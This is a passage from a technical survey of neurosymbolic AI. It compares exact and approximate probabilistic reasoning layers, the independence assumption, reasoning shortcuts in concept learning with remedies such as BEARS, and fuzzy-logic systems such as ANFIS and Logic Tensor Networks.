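Running a suitable circuit takes time proportional to its size, but in the worst case that size grows exponentially with the formula, as *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes. A 9×9 Sudoku grid has $9^{81}$ possible fillings, of which about $6.67 \times 10^{21}$ are valid. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), no existing compiler can turn the rules of 9×9 Sudoku into a usable circuit.

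Whether exact calculation is possible depends on a problem's structure as well as its size. In multi-digit addition, each column affects the next only through the carry, so a system can work through the columns one at a time. *EM-NeSy* (2026) handles 100-digit numbers with exact inference by passing partial results between neighboring parts of the problem. DeepStochLog, an older system, could not reach 15 digits on the same task because of knowledge compilation. Sudoku lacks the chain-like structure of addition because every cell shares rules with 20 others.

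### What approximate systems achieve

Scallop avoids the full sum by keeping only the $k$ most probable proofs, where a proof is a set of facts sufficient for the conclusion. "Stop" has two proofs, one from the red light and one from the pedestrian. With $k = 1$, Scallop would keep only the red-light proof and return 0.90 instead of 0.92. The error is small here, but it depends on how much probability the discarded proofs would add, and fixing $k$ doesn't limit that amount.

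Valentin and colleagues limit the error directly. Their system, DPNL, assigns values to concepts one at a time and checks after each whether the label is already determined. Once "red light" is true, the car must stop whatever the value of "pedestrian", so DPNL can count the full 0.9 probability of a red light toward "stop". The probability of "stop" must then lie between 0.9 and 1. DPNL can return this interval if time is short, or examine the remaining cases until both bounds meet at 0.92.

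A-NeSI, a third approach, trains additional neural networks to predict the result of the reasoning. Valentin and colleagues compared all of these on digit addition, and found these shares of correct sums:

| System | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (exact) | 0.910 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL (exact) | 0.910 | 0.874 | 0.832 | timed out |
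| DPNL (stopped early) | 0.912 | 0.864 | 0.827 | 0.723 |
| Scallop (top $k$ proofs) | 0.826 | 0.752 | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI (best variant at 4 digits) | 0.895 | 0.771 | 0.658 | 0.702 |

Stopping early barely reduces accuracy, and at four digits it cuts the reasoning time per training example from 6.1 to 0.27 seconds. At eight digits, DPNL's small lead over A-NeSI means little because its standard deviation across runs was 0.257, compared with 0.031 for A-NeSI. A-NeSI was also more than 50 times faster.

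The table does not fairly rank what each system can do, because training was short except at eight digits. A-NeSI's developers report 0.926 at four digits with longer training. In another of the paper's experiments, systems identified plant species from leaf images using a fixed decision tree. DPNL reached an accuracy of 0.81 and DeepProbLog 0.43, although both compute the same sum exactly. The gap presumably comes from how the systems were trained or implemented, so accuracy figures like these are a rather poor measure of the quality of the reasoning.

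For addition, scale is no longer the main obstacle. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.0% accuracy on 15-digit numbers for the best exact system and 77.3% for the paper's own approximate system. A correct answer requires reading 30 digits correctly, so 79% accuracy implies that the network reads over 99% of individual digits correctly. The paper also tests route-finding on a 30×30 map, where five possible costs per square make $5^{900}$ combinations. Its system found a lowest-cost route 97.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the next-best approximate system that predicts costs in the same way.

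Approximation can also change what the network learns. Many systems evaluate each rule separately and multiply the results, as if the rules were independent. If two rules each require only that a light is red, and the probability of that is 0.9, multiplying gives 0.81, although the true probability that both are satisfied is 0.9. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* found that this approximation did little harm when networks learned from Sudoku boards, where all methods recognized close to 99% of the digits, but did real harm when they learned from addition problems. When a system adds 27 and 15, the units column produces a carry that the tens column has to use. A system that treats the columns separately can assume a carry in one and no carry in the other, which makes the training signal for the digits less clear. The paper's own method compresses the rules but keeps the links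 between them, and it learned about as well as exact compilation wherever exact compilation was feasible.

The same study shows a risk in using an approximate layer as an explanation, because the layer can evidently get a total right by counting the wrong cases. Some heavily compressed versions of the 9×9 Sudoku rules estimated the number of valid boards well but were poor at distinguishing valid boards from invalid ones.

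How much an approximation affects interpretability depends on its type. Scallop's retained proofs are an accurate list of what it used, and a short list may be easier to read. DPNL's interval shows how much the system left unexamined. But in one variant of A-NeSI, the additional network can supply the final answer. A second black box then replaces the readable step, and the rule describes what that network was trained to imitate.

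### Rules in the decision or only in training

The semantic loss, introduced in 2018, uses the same sum for a different purpose. The network outputs both concepts and a label, and during training it pays a penalty for concepts that do not fit the correct label:

$$\text{SL} = -\ln \sum_{c\,:\,(c,\,y)\,\models\,K} p(c \mid x)$$

For an image labeled "stop", outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of $-\ln 0.92 = 0.08$. If the network lowered its output for the red light from 0.9 to 0.1, the sum would fall to 0.28 and the penalty would rise to 1.27. Developers add this penalty to the usual training objective. After training they can discard the rule, which saves memory, and each decision then takes a single pass through the network.

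The label can then contradict the concepts. For example, the network could output 0.9 for "red light" and still choose "go". Marconato and colleagues note that the semantic loss rules out such conflicts only if training drives it to exactly zero, and even then they may reappear on new images. They also report that both approaches produce concept extractors that comply with the rules at the theoretical optimum. The approaches therefore differ in whether the rule takes part in the decision, and so in whether an explanation can faithfully cite it. Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic, fall between the two because their decisions draw on the rules but can still break them.

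The approaches also differ in the rules they can express. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) explains that the semantic loss is limited to propositional logic, whose statements, such as "there is a red light", are about fixed items. DeepProbLog uses first-order logic, which can state a rule once for all vehicles or all pairs of digits.

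Even a layer that takes part in the decision may lose its guarantee when it approximates. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) tested this on 30×30 route maps, where exact methods ran out of time and approximate ones produced a valid path less than 7% of the time. The paper's own layer always produced one. It settles one variable at a time and changes the network's output just enough for a permitted value to rank highest. For example, if a shape must be yellow but the network gives yellow 0.3 and another color 0.5, the layer changes yellow to 0.405 and the other color to 0.395.

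This enforces the rule, but a user who read the 0.405 as the probability that the shape is yellow would misunderstand it, because that probability is 1 given the rule.

Approximation doesn't have to produce invalid paths, either. In the route experiments of *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, the network estimates the costs and an exact search algorithm then draws the route, so the result is always a valid path, though not always the lowest-cost one. The risk of an invalid path depends on whether the approximation affects only training or also the step that produces the output.

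### The independence assumption

The 0.92 for "stop" depends on multiplying 0.9 by 0.2, which relies on the independence assumption that, given the image, the probability of one concept does not depend on another. With this assumption, the network needs to output only 20 probabilities for 20 yes-or-no concepts, instead of one for each of 1,048,576 combinations, and circuits can handle those 20 probabilities efficiently.

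The assumption can be wrong even when each number is well calibrated. By the laws of probability,

$$p(\text{stop}) = p(\text{red light}) + p(\text{pedestrian}) - p(\text{both})$$

so the answer depends on how often the two occur together:

| Relation between the concepts | p(both) | p(stop) |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is present only if there is a red light | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.92 |
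| A pedestrian is present whenever there is no red light | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The range is narrow here because a red light is already very likely. Suppose instead that the camera shows a red patch in the fog that is certainly either a traffic light or a pedestrian's coat. The network gives each a probability of 0.5, which is correct. The probability that the car should stop is 1, since one of the two is there, but the calculation that assumes independence gives $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. If the two concepts were always present or absent together, the right answer would be 0.5, and the calculation would still give 0.75.

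During training, the independence assumption can push the network into unjustified certainty. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use the example of a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. A network might reasonably give even odds to "only red" and "only green". But with independent outputs of 0.5 each, it also gives a probability of 0.25 to the forbidden case of both. It can rule out that case only by setting the probability of one light to zero, even if the image gives no reason to prefer either. They prove that, in general, a network with independent outputs can satisfy a rule completely only by becoming certain about enough concepts to guarantee that the rule holds. For the red patch in the fog, the network could be certain about stopping only if it were certain that the patch was a traffic light or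 certain that it was a pedestrian. This false certainty also helps to hide wrongly learned concepts.

A developer can write known dependencies into the program, for example by adding a variable for "exactly one of the two". The diffusion system that van Krieken and colleagues built in 2025 learns the dependencies instead. It starts with all concepts blank and fills them in over several steps, taking into account those already filled in. If it has chosen "red light" as the source of the patch, it can set "pedestrian" to "no". The system repeats this process many times, applies the rule to each completed scene and takes the most frequent label.

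On a dataset of real driving scenes, this cut the calibration error of the concepts from 0.39 with DeepProbLog to 0.19, while the score for the predicted actions fell from 63.7 to 61.7. An ensemble of independent networks had a slightly lower calibration error, at 0.16. Modeling dependencies evidently helps, but these errors are still far too large for a layer whose calculations assume that a concept with a probability of 0.9 is present nine times in ten.

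### The limits of the guarantee

An exact reasoning layer gives zero probability to any label that contradicts the rules under every combination of concepts. Marconato and colleagues add that this can hold even for images unlike the training data, because it follows from the rules rather than from what the network learned. A user can also inspect each step, from the concept probabilities through the sums to the label. For the car example, a person can do this by hand in a minute. In a circuit with thousands of operations, a person can still inspect each step but would need software to find which concepts determined the label.

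A decision that complies with the rules can still be wrong. Konathala and colleagues report that their layer got 66% of Sudoku boards right, compared with 25% for the strongest scalable competitor. Because the layer guarantees valid output, the other 34% must have satisfied every rule of Sudoku and still been wrong.

The rules apply to the concepts, and only the network connects the concepts to the image. *DeepProofLog* (2025) describes its decisions as "fully interpretable" because each comes with a proof, but it makes this claim about filling gaps in a knowledge graph, where the facts are symbols from the start. A car's proof begins with a network output such as "red light: 0.9", and the proof can't show whether that number came from a red light. If the network misses a red light and detects no pedestrian, the logic layer will correctly apply its rule and derive "go", and the car will drive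 through the red light.

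## Correct decisions from wrongly learned concepts

In a hypothetical case, the car's camera shows a pedestrian crossing while the traffic light is green. The network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. The reasoning layer computes a probability of 0.92 for "stop", and the car stops, which matches the image's label. The system has done well by every measure used in training, but it has mistaken the pedestrian for a red light. If it does so regularly, it has learned a reasoning shortcut.

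### A remapping that leaves the labels alone

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, give a formal definition. Let $c$ be the true combination of concepts in an image and $\beta$ the rule that turns a combination into a label. A function $\alpha$ describes what the network reports: when the truth is $c$, it outputs $\alpha(c)$. The labels stay correct if

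$$\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ that occurs in the data}$$

The network can meet this condition by predicting the true concepts, so that $\alpha(c) = c$. Any other $\alpha$ that meets the condition is a reasoning shortcut. The definition assumes that each image fully determines its concepts and that the concepts fully determine the label, so it excludes errors caused by fog or a blocked view.

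For the car, one shortcut reports a red light whenever there is any reason to stop:

| In the image | Correct label | Concepts reported | Label from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | neither | go |
| red light only | stop | red light only | stop |
| pedestrian only | stop | red light only | stop |
| both | stop | red light only | stop |

There are many other shortcuts. "Neither" is the only combination that produces "go", so the network has to identify it correctly. The network can map each of the three "stop" combinations to any of the three without changing a label, which makes $3^3 = 27$ possible functions. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. If the training images already include all four combinations, a million more images labeled "stop" and "go" would not rule out any of the 26.

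The mistake becomes dangerous when the concepts are used with a different rule. In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues consider an emergency in which the car may ignore red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. With the same outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the new rule gives "go" a probability of 0.8, and the car drives toward the person on the crossing. Its explanation would be that there is an emergency and no pedestrian. The emergency rule is sensible and the layer applies it correctly. According to the survey, shortcuts also undermine formal verification, where software checks a statement such as "the car always stops for pedestrians". The check relies on the network's "pedestrian" output, so the car could pass it and still hit someone.

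### Sums with more than one solution

DeepProbLog learned to read digits from training labels that gave only their sums. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) illustrates this setting with images of a 3 and a 2 labelled 5, a sum that 1 and 4 or 0 and 5 would also produce. This worked for DeepProbLog because, over many examples, usually only the correct reading fits every sum. How well it works depends on which sums the training set contains.

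Suppose that the training set contains only two kinds of example, 3 + 2 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, and that the same network reads every digit. Write $a_3$ for the value that it assigns to images of a 3, and so on. Training requires only that

$$a_3 + a_2 = 5, \qquad a_4 + a_5 = 9$$

The first equation has six solutions in single digits and the second has ten, so 60 readings fit the data and 59 of them are wrong. A third kind of example, 3 + 4 = 7, cuts the number of readings to six. One of the remaining wrong readings reads 3 as 0, 2 as 5, 4 as 7 and 5 as 2. It gets all three training sums right but gives 2 for 3 + 5. Adding the example 2 + 2 = 4 leaves only the correct reading, because $a_2$ must then be 2, and the other three values follow.

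Researchers call concepts identifiable when the available information rules out every reading except the correct one. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* describes a task at the other extreme. The system sees three images of digits and is told only that the first two digits add up to the third. It can always satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0.

Such failures are easy to produce. The test suite rsbench, released in 2024, contains tasks designed to have shortcuts. One of them, MNIST-Half, is a version of digit addition that uses only some sums of the digits 0 to 4. Van Krieken and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on it and found that it got 98.2% of sums right when the digits appeared in familiar combinations, although it read only 42.8% of the digits correctly. When the same digits appeared in new combinations, it got 5.8% of the sums right.

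### Eleven runs out of twenty

The 2025 paper on independence also contains an experiment small enough to analyze completely. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a network on pairs of images, each a handwritten 0 or 1. The label was 1 if the digits differed and 0 if they matched (the XOR function). The network classified each digit separately, and training used only the pair labels. Reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gives the same label for every pair, because the swap doesn't change whether two digits match.

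All 20 training runs learned to predict the labels. Nine of them also learned to read the digits correctly, but the other 11 read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Both groups were highly confident. The paper reports an average digit accuracy of 45%, with a standard deviation of 51 points, although each run was right either almost always or almost never. Only the random starting weights determined whether a run learned the correct digits or swapped them.

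The data support both readings equally, so an ideal system would give each a probability of 0.5. For an image of a 0 followed by a 1, it would assign 0.5 to the pair (0, 1) and 0.5 to (1, 0). A network with independent outputs cannot do this. If each digit has a probability of 0.5 of being a 1, the four pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) all get 0.25, and the probability that the digits differ is only 0.5. The outputs would correctly reflect the uncertainty about each digit but would no longer predict the label.

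No other choice of numbers helps. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the first and the second digit are 1. To be certain that the digits differ, the network has to rule out both matching pairs:

$$ab = 0, \qquad (1-a)(1-b) = 0$$

The first equation requires $a$ or $b$ to be 0, and the second requires one of them to be 1. The only solutions are $a=0, b=1$ and $a=1, b=0$, so the network can get the label right only if it is certain about both digits.

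The two solutions are also disconnected, which van Krieken and colleagues had proved in 2024 is usual for such systems. If a training run that has settled on the swapped digits moves in a straight line toward the correct ones, the probability of the right label falls from 1 to 0.5 halfway. Ordinary training works only to raise that probability, so it doesn't push the network through this drop.

The 2025 paper proves that this holds in general. An independent network can represent uncertainty between several readings only if they agree on some concepts and include every combination of values for the rest. This happens, for example, when the label depends on the first concept but not the second, but useful rules rarely contain concepts that don't affect the label.

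### Why shortcuts arise

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four factors, the first of which is the knowledge in the rules. The car's rule treats "red light" and "pedestrian" the same way, so one can stand in for the other. The emergency rule treats them differently.

The training data are the second factor. In the addition example, two more kinds of sum were enough to identify all the digits, but with the car's original rule, collecting more images of the same kind would not help. Developers therefore need to know whether they lack data or rules.

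Besides its tasks, rsbench includes formal procedures that can sometimes show, before training, whether a task has shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies whether a given set of constraints allows shortcuts and how much computation it takes to find out.

The training objective also matters, because it normally rewards only correct labels. Developers can add a penalty for failing to reconstruct the image from its concepts. This would discourage the network from reading every digit as 0, since it could not reconstruct both a 3 and a 7 from the same value. It would not prevent the swap in the XOR task, because a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 keeps the information needed to reconstruct both.

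The fourth factor is the network's architecture. In the XOR task, a network that read both images together could treat each of the four pairs separately. Each pair has two possible readings that give the right label, so $2^4 = 16$ functions would fit, 15 of them wrong. Because the actual network read one digit at a time, the swap was the only wrong function that fit. How the network is connected to the rules may also matter. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, put rules and constraints into a single matrix and conclude that design choices of this kind are critical for reducing shortcuts.

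### Giving the concepts their intended meaning

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves. If people mark the pedestrians in some of the training images, training can penalize the network for reporting them as red lights. This can prevent shortcuts altogether, but it brings back the annotation work that these systems were supposed to avoid.

Choosing the right images to label can reduce the number of labels needed. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested this on pictures of simple colored shapes. They first trained DeepProbLog with ten labeled red squares, then let it request labels for the objects whose concepts it predicted with the least confidence. With ordinary DeepProbLog, this worked no better than choosing at random, and concept accuracy leveled off at about 75%, because the system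 was as confident about its wrong concepts as about its right ones. When the researchers improved its uncertainty estimates with their method, BEARS, concept accuracy rose above 90% after 50 requests.

A second remedy is multi-task training, in which the same concepts have to serve several rules. Suppose that the car also trains on emergencies, that a switch reliably indicates them, and that the training data show every combination of concepts both with and without an emergency:

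| In the image | Normal rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|
| neither | go | go |
| red light only | stop | go |
| pedestrian only | stop | stop |
| both | stop | stop |

A network that reported a lone pedestrian as a red light would now get the emergency label wrong. Of the 27 functions, only four fit both columns, and all four report pedestrians correctly. When a pedestrian is present, the network can still be wrong about the red light, because neither rule depends on the light in that case. So the second task removes the dangerous shortcuts, but developers have to find such a task and collect labels for it.

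Other remedies, such as the reconstruction penalty, need no additional labels. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues report that these remedies reduce the number of shortcuts, especially when combined, but cannot prevent them in every application. The 2026 survey still lists effective prevention without high annotation costs as an open problem.

### Admitting the ambiguity

If developers cannot prevent a shortcut, they can still try to make the system unsure of the affected concepts. BEARS, a special kind of ensemble, aims to do this. For example, one network might report both red lights and pedestrians as red lights, while another reports both as pedestrians. Both networks are certain, and both give the correct label, "stop". Averaging their outputs gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each in any scene with one or the other, while "stop" keeps a probability of 1. Both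 networks recognize green lights, so the ensemble stays confident about those.

Each network has to pass its concepts through the rule before the system averages the labels. If the system averaged the concepts first and then treated them as independent, the probability of "stop" would drop to 0.75, as it did for the red patch in the fog.

Networks trained separately in the usual way may all learn the same shortcut. BEARS therefore trains them one after another, and network $t$ maximizes

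$$\log p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, \bar p) + \gamma_2\, H(p_t)$$

The first term rewards correct labels. The second rewards concept outputs $p_t$ that differ from $\bar p$, the average output of the networks trained so far, and the third rewards uncertainty within the network itself. The developers choose the weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$.

On MNIST-Half, Marconato and colleagues found that BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's concept calibration error from 0.69 to 0.37. An ordinary ensemble reduced it only to 0.64, and Monte Carlo dropout left it at 0.69. DeepProbLog's confidence in its labels did not reveal the problem, since its label calibration error was just 0.02. On real driving scenes, BEARS reduced concept calibration error from 0.84 to 0.58 across all concepts, and from 0.75 to 0.14 for the concepts relevant to going forward or stopping.

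The neurosymbolic diffusion models of 2025 can represent the same kind of uncertainty in one network, because they fill in each concept based partly on earlier choices. Van Krieken and colleagues compared them with DeepProbLog and BEARS on two rsbench tasks. In the second task, Even-Odd, every digit is ambiguous.

| Task and system | Labels correct | Concepts correct | Concept calibration error |
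|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog | 98.2% | 42.8% | 0.69 |
| MNIST-Half, BEARS with DeepProbLog | 99.2% | 43.3% | 0.37 |
| MNIST-Half, diffusion | 99.1% | 71.2% | 0.05 |
| Even-Odd, DeepProbLog | 70.8% | 0.4% | 0.81 |
| Even-Odd, BEARS with DeepProbLog | 92.0% | 0.5% | 0.29 |
| Even-Odd, diffusion | 98.3% | 20.3% | 0.03 |

BEARS lowers the system's confidence in its wrong concepts but hardly corrects any. The diffusion model also identifies more digits correctly, which is surprising because the labels don't provide enough information to identify them. One possible reason is that DeepProbLog learned nearly the same wrong reading in every run, while a model that spreads its probability over several readings will sometimes give the right one the highest probability. Still, on new combinations of the MNIST-Half digits, the diffusion model got only 28.3% of the sums right, and on the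 Even-Odd task it got almost none.

The table shows the better-calibrated of two versions of the diffusion model. This version needs the rules in a form that allows exact calculation, which is impractical for large problems. The other version identified more MNIST-Half digits correctly (79.4%), but its calibration error was 0.38, no better than that of BEARS.

On real driving scenes, neither BEARS nor the diffusion model learned the concepts well, despite their better calibration. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed concepts and false alarms, DeepProbLog scored 10.4 for its concepts, the diffusion model 18.5 and BEARS 19.3. DeepProbLog's concept score on the same dataset was 34 in the BEARS paper, which is also poor, so that paper's figures are not directly comparable with these.

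If developers know exactly which concepts the rules cannot distinguish, they may not need another network. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, list all the ways of exchanging concepts that leave the labels unchanged, apply each to the output of a single trained network, and average the results. In the XOR task, averaging the network's reading with its swapped version keeps the label the same and gives each reading a probability of 0.5.

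The researchers tested averaging on digits from 0 to 5, with a rule that gave 1 and 2 one label and 3, 4 and 5 another. For these ambiguous digits, averaging cut the calibration error from 0.588 to 0.013. BEARS reached 0.102, and a diffusion model with ten times as much training reached 0.021. The comparison favors averaging, because the researchers gave only that method the list of interchangeable digits. The method is exact only if the concepts are fully interchangeable, and so far it has worked only on small digit tasks.

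The same paper shows how much an ordinary ensemble's calibration depends on luck. In a variant of the XOR task, 11 of 20 networks again learned the wrong reading. The researchers split the 20 into two ensembles of ten, which had calibration errors of 0.589 and 0.005. The second error was so low because that ensemble happened to be evenly divided between networks with the right reading and networks with the wrong one.

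A network can also have a low calibration error while labelling concepts no better than chance. In one of their experiments, an independent network learned to output 0.5 for every concept in every image. Its calibration error was only 0.016, but just 50.1% of its labels were right. Calibration figures for concepts therefore mean little unless label accuracy is reported with them.

### The dispute over independence

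Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) dispute that the independence assumption is to blame. In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, they argue that the 2024 results came from an unusual way of training. Van Krieken and colleagues had used an example in which a red and a green light must not both be on, with a training objective that considered only cases that obey the rule. With the original semantic loss, the model also learns from cases that break the rule.

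Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires repeated the example with both kinds of case, using a handwritten 1 for a light that is on and a 0 for one that is off. They found false certainty not in the independent networks but in a joint network, which drops the independence assumption and outputs one probability for each of the four combinations. For most inputs that obeyed the rule, the joint network gave most of the probability to the same permitted combination, whichever lights were on.

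The mathematics of softmax explains this. Let $S$ be the total probability of the permitted combinations. If training adjusts the scores directly, a step raises the score of a permitted combination $m$ in proportion to

$$p_m \cdot \frac{1-S}{S}$$

A combination with a probability of 0.5 gets a larger push than one with 0.3, even if both are equally acceptable, so an accidental early lead keeps growing.

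In their reply, van Krieken and colleagues accept that joint networks have this problem but point out that the traffic-light task contains no shortcut. The rule is broken only when both lights are on, so the network learns from these cases what a 1 looks like and can then work out from the permitted cases what a 0 looks like. The concepts are therefore identifiable, and a network that is certain about them is correct.

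They trained several networks on both tasks, with two different objectives. The ordinary objective rewards correct labels. The uniform one pulls the network toward equal probabilities for all combinations that fit the label. The "sequential" network in the table predicts the second digit after taking the first into account. All the networks listed got more than 99% of the labels right:

| Network and objective | Traffic light: concepts correct | Calibration error | XOR: concepts correct | Calibration error |
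|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ordinary | 99.9% | 0.00 | 45.0% | 0.55 |
| Joint, ordinary | 69.3% | 0.30 | 53.6% | 0.45 |
| Sequential, ordinary | 99.9% | 0.00 | 45.0% | 0.55 |
| Joint, uniform | 75.7% | 0.01 | 45.6% | 0.07 |
| Sequential, uniform | 88.8% | 0.15 | 51.0% | 0.10 |

Each side is right about its own task, since assuming independence did no harm where the labels identified the concepts but produced confident errors where they did not. Even without that assumption, the sequential network did just as badly on XOR until the researchers changed the objective, and the change made it less accurate and less well calibrated on the traffic lights. No method in the table does best on both tasks, so developers have to know whether their labels identify the concepts.

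The car task allows shortcuts, as XOR does, even though its rule has the same logical form as the traffic-light rule. In both rules, one combination produces one label and the other three produce the opposite label. The traffic-light task is solvable because each light has its own image and the network processes the images separately. The car's network receives the red light and the pedestrian in one image, so all 26 shortcuts remain possible.

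The disagreement is partly about what counts as an independent system. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* calls independence a modeling choice that the field does not need. Van Krieken and colleagues agree that a programmer can add variables to DeepProbLog to represent dependencies, but reply that standard benchmarks come with fixed programs and that researchers who use them rarely add such variables.

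### What happens to the explanation

The reasoning layer remains faithful even when there is a shortcut. If the car stops for a pedestrian at a green light and reports "stop, because there is a red light (0.9)", the layer did use that value, and the car would not have stopped without it. The explanation correctly describes the system's inference, but "red light" misdescribes the image. In this network, the label means something closer to "a reason to stop".

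To catch this, a user has to compare the concepts with the image, and will notice nothing as long as the images show only red lights. The error can show up in images that distinguish the concepts, such as one of a pedestrian at a green light. A fairly small set of such images, with the concepts labeled, could expose the shortcut even if labeling the whole training set would cost too much.

Renaming the concepts afterwards works in some cases. One labeled digit is enough to show that an XOR network has swapped 0 and 1, and exchanging the names corrects every later explanation. The car's network, however, may give the same output for red lights and pedestrians. "Reason to stop" would then be an accurate name for that output, but the emergency rule requires telling the two apart.

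A system whose outputs reflect the ambiguity can give a more accurate explanation. The two-network ensemble would report "red light" and "pedestrian" at 0.5 each and "stop" at 1, meaning that the car stopped for one or the other but the system cannot determine which. This is less satisfying than "because there is a red light", but it would warn an engineer not to use these concepts with the emergency rule.

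## Fuzzy rules and belief functions

In probabilistic logic, the network's 0.9 for "red light" is the chance that the light is red. Fuzzy logic, which the engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, treats such a number as a degree of truth. Suppose a pedestrian stands exactly 10 meters from the car. "The pedestrian is near" is not clearly true or false, and a fuzzy system might give it a truth value of 0.6. Measuring the distance again would not change this value, because the distance is already known. If the car instead gives a probability of 0.6 that a shape in the fog is a pedestrian, a closer look would move that number toward 0 or 1.

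Fuzzy logic suits terms without sharp boundaries, such as "near", "fast" or "high blood pressure". Many hybrid systems also put the network's outputs into fuzzy formulas for questions that are seldom a matter of degree, such as whether a traffic light is red, because these formulas take little computation and are easy to train.

### From measurements to a braking command

A neuro-fuzzy system consists of fuzzy rules with adjustable numbers, which developers train in much the same way as the weights of a neural network. The classic design is ANFIS, the adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system. Suppose that it controls the car's brakes with two rules:

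- If the pedestrian is near and the car is fast, brake at 90% of full force.
- If the pedestrian is far, brake at 10%.

Membership functions first turn the measurements into truth values. A common choice is a bell curve with center $\mu$ and width $\sigma$:

$$M(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose "near" is centered at 0 meters with a width of 10 meters, "far" at 40 meters with a width of 15 meters, and "fast" at 50 km/h with a width of 20 km/h. A pedestrian at 10 meters is then "near" to degree 0.61 and "far" to degree 0.14, and a car at 40 km/h is "fast" to degree 0.88.

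ANFIS then multiplies the truth values of each rule's conditions to get its firing strength. The first rule fires at 0.61 × 0.88 = 0.54 and the second at 0.14. The output is the average of the two commands, weighted by firing strength:

$$\frac{0.54 \times 0.90 + 0.14 \times 0.10}{0.54 + 0.14} = 0.74$$

The car brakes at 74% of full force, mainly because the pedestrian is near and the car is fast. Anyone can check this explanation by deleting the first rule, which would lower the command to 10%.

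Training can move the centers and widths, so a curve still labeled "near" might end up centered at 30 meters. This is easier to catch than a wrongly learned "red light", because a plot of the curve shows which distances now count as near. The plot helps only because distance is a measurement with a known meaning, unlike a pixel value.

### Equivalent rules, different answers

Fuzzy logic computes the truth of "A or B" from the truth values $a$ and $b$ alone. There are several formulas for this. The product family uses $a + b - ab$, the Łukasiewicz family $\min(1, a+b)$, and the Gödel family $\max(a, b)$. With 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", they compare with probability as follows:

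| Statement | Probability | Product | Łukasiewicz | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red or red | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| red or not red | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| red or pedestrian | 0.92 if independent | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Repeating a statement adds no information, so the probability of "red or red" stays at 0.9. The product formula gives 0.99 because it combines the two mentions of the red light as if they were independent. The Gödel formula gets this case right but gives only 0.9 to "red or not red", which is always true. Probability avoids both mistakes by accounting for how the two statements are related.

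This can change decisions. "Stop if there is a red light, or a red light and a pedestrian" is logically the same rule as "stop if there is a red light". Under the product formulas, the longer version gets 0.9 + 0.18 − 0.162 = 0.918 and the shorter one 0.9. If the car needed 0.91 to stop, it would stop only under the longer version. A user could not predict this from the rules without knowing the formula behind "or".

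The choice of family may matter less for accuracy. *A Neuro-Symbolic System for Interpretable Multimodal Physiological Signals Integration* (Jamalifard, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested all three in a system that detects fatigue. Accuracy was 72.0% with the product formulas, 72.9% with Łukasiewicz and 72.2% with Gödel, while the standard deviation across participants was about 12 points.

### Training a network to satisfy rules

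Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy formulas mainly to train neural networks. The networks assign a truth value to each basic statement, such as "this image shows a red light". The formulas combine these values into a truth value for each rule, and training adjusts the networks to make the rules as true as possible across the data.

For the rule "if there is a red light, stop", one common formula gives the truth value

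$$1 - r + rs$$

where $r$ is the truth of "red light" and $s$ the truth of "stop". With $r = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$, the rule is true only to degree 0.19. Training can improve this by raising $s$, with a strength of 0.9, or by lowering $r$, also with a strength of 0.9. So the network is pushed as hard to deny the red light as to stop for it, unless labels for either one correct it. This is another way for concepts to lose their meaning while the rules look satisfied.

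*Neuro-LENS*, by Murtas, Boeva and Tsiporkova, describes LogicLSTM, an application that diagnoses gearbox faults. Its developers added a Logic Tensor Network with hand-written expert rules to a network they had already trained on sensor data. LogicLSTM outperformed the purely neural systems they compared it with. This result is a reason to add rules during training, but it gives little indication of whether a rule explains any particular diagnosis.

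### What the rules of KANFIS explain

ANFIS becomes impractical with many inputs. With $M$ fuzzy sets for each of $N$ inputs, a complete set of rules has $M^N$ rules, one for each combination of fuzzy sets. A forest cover dataset has 54 inputs, so even two fuzzy sets per input would require about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ rules.

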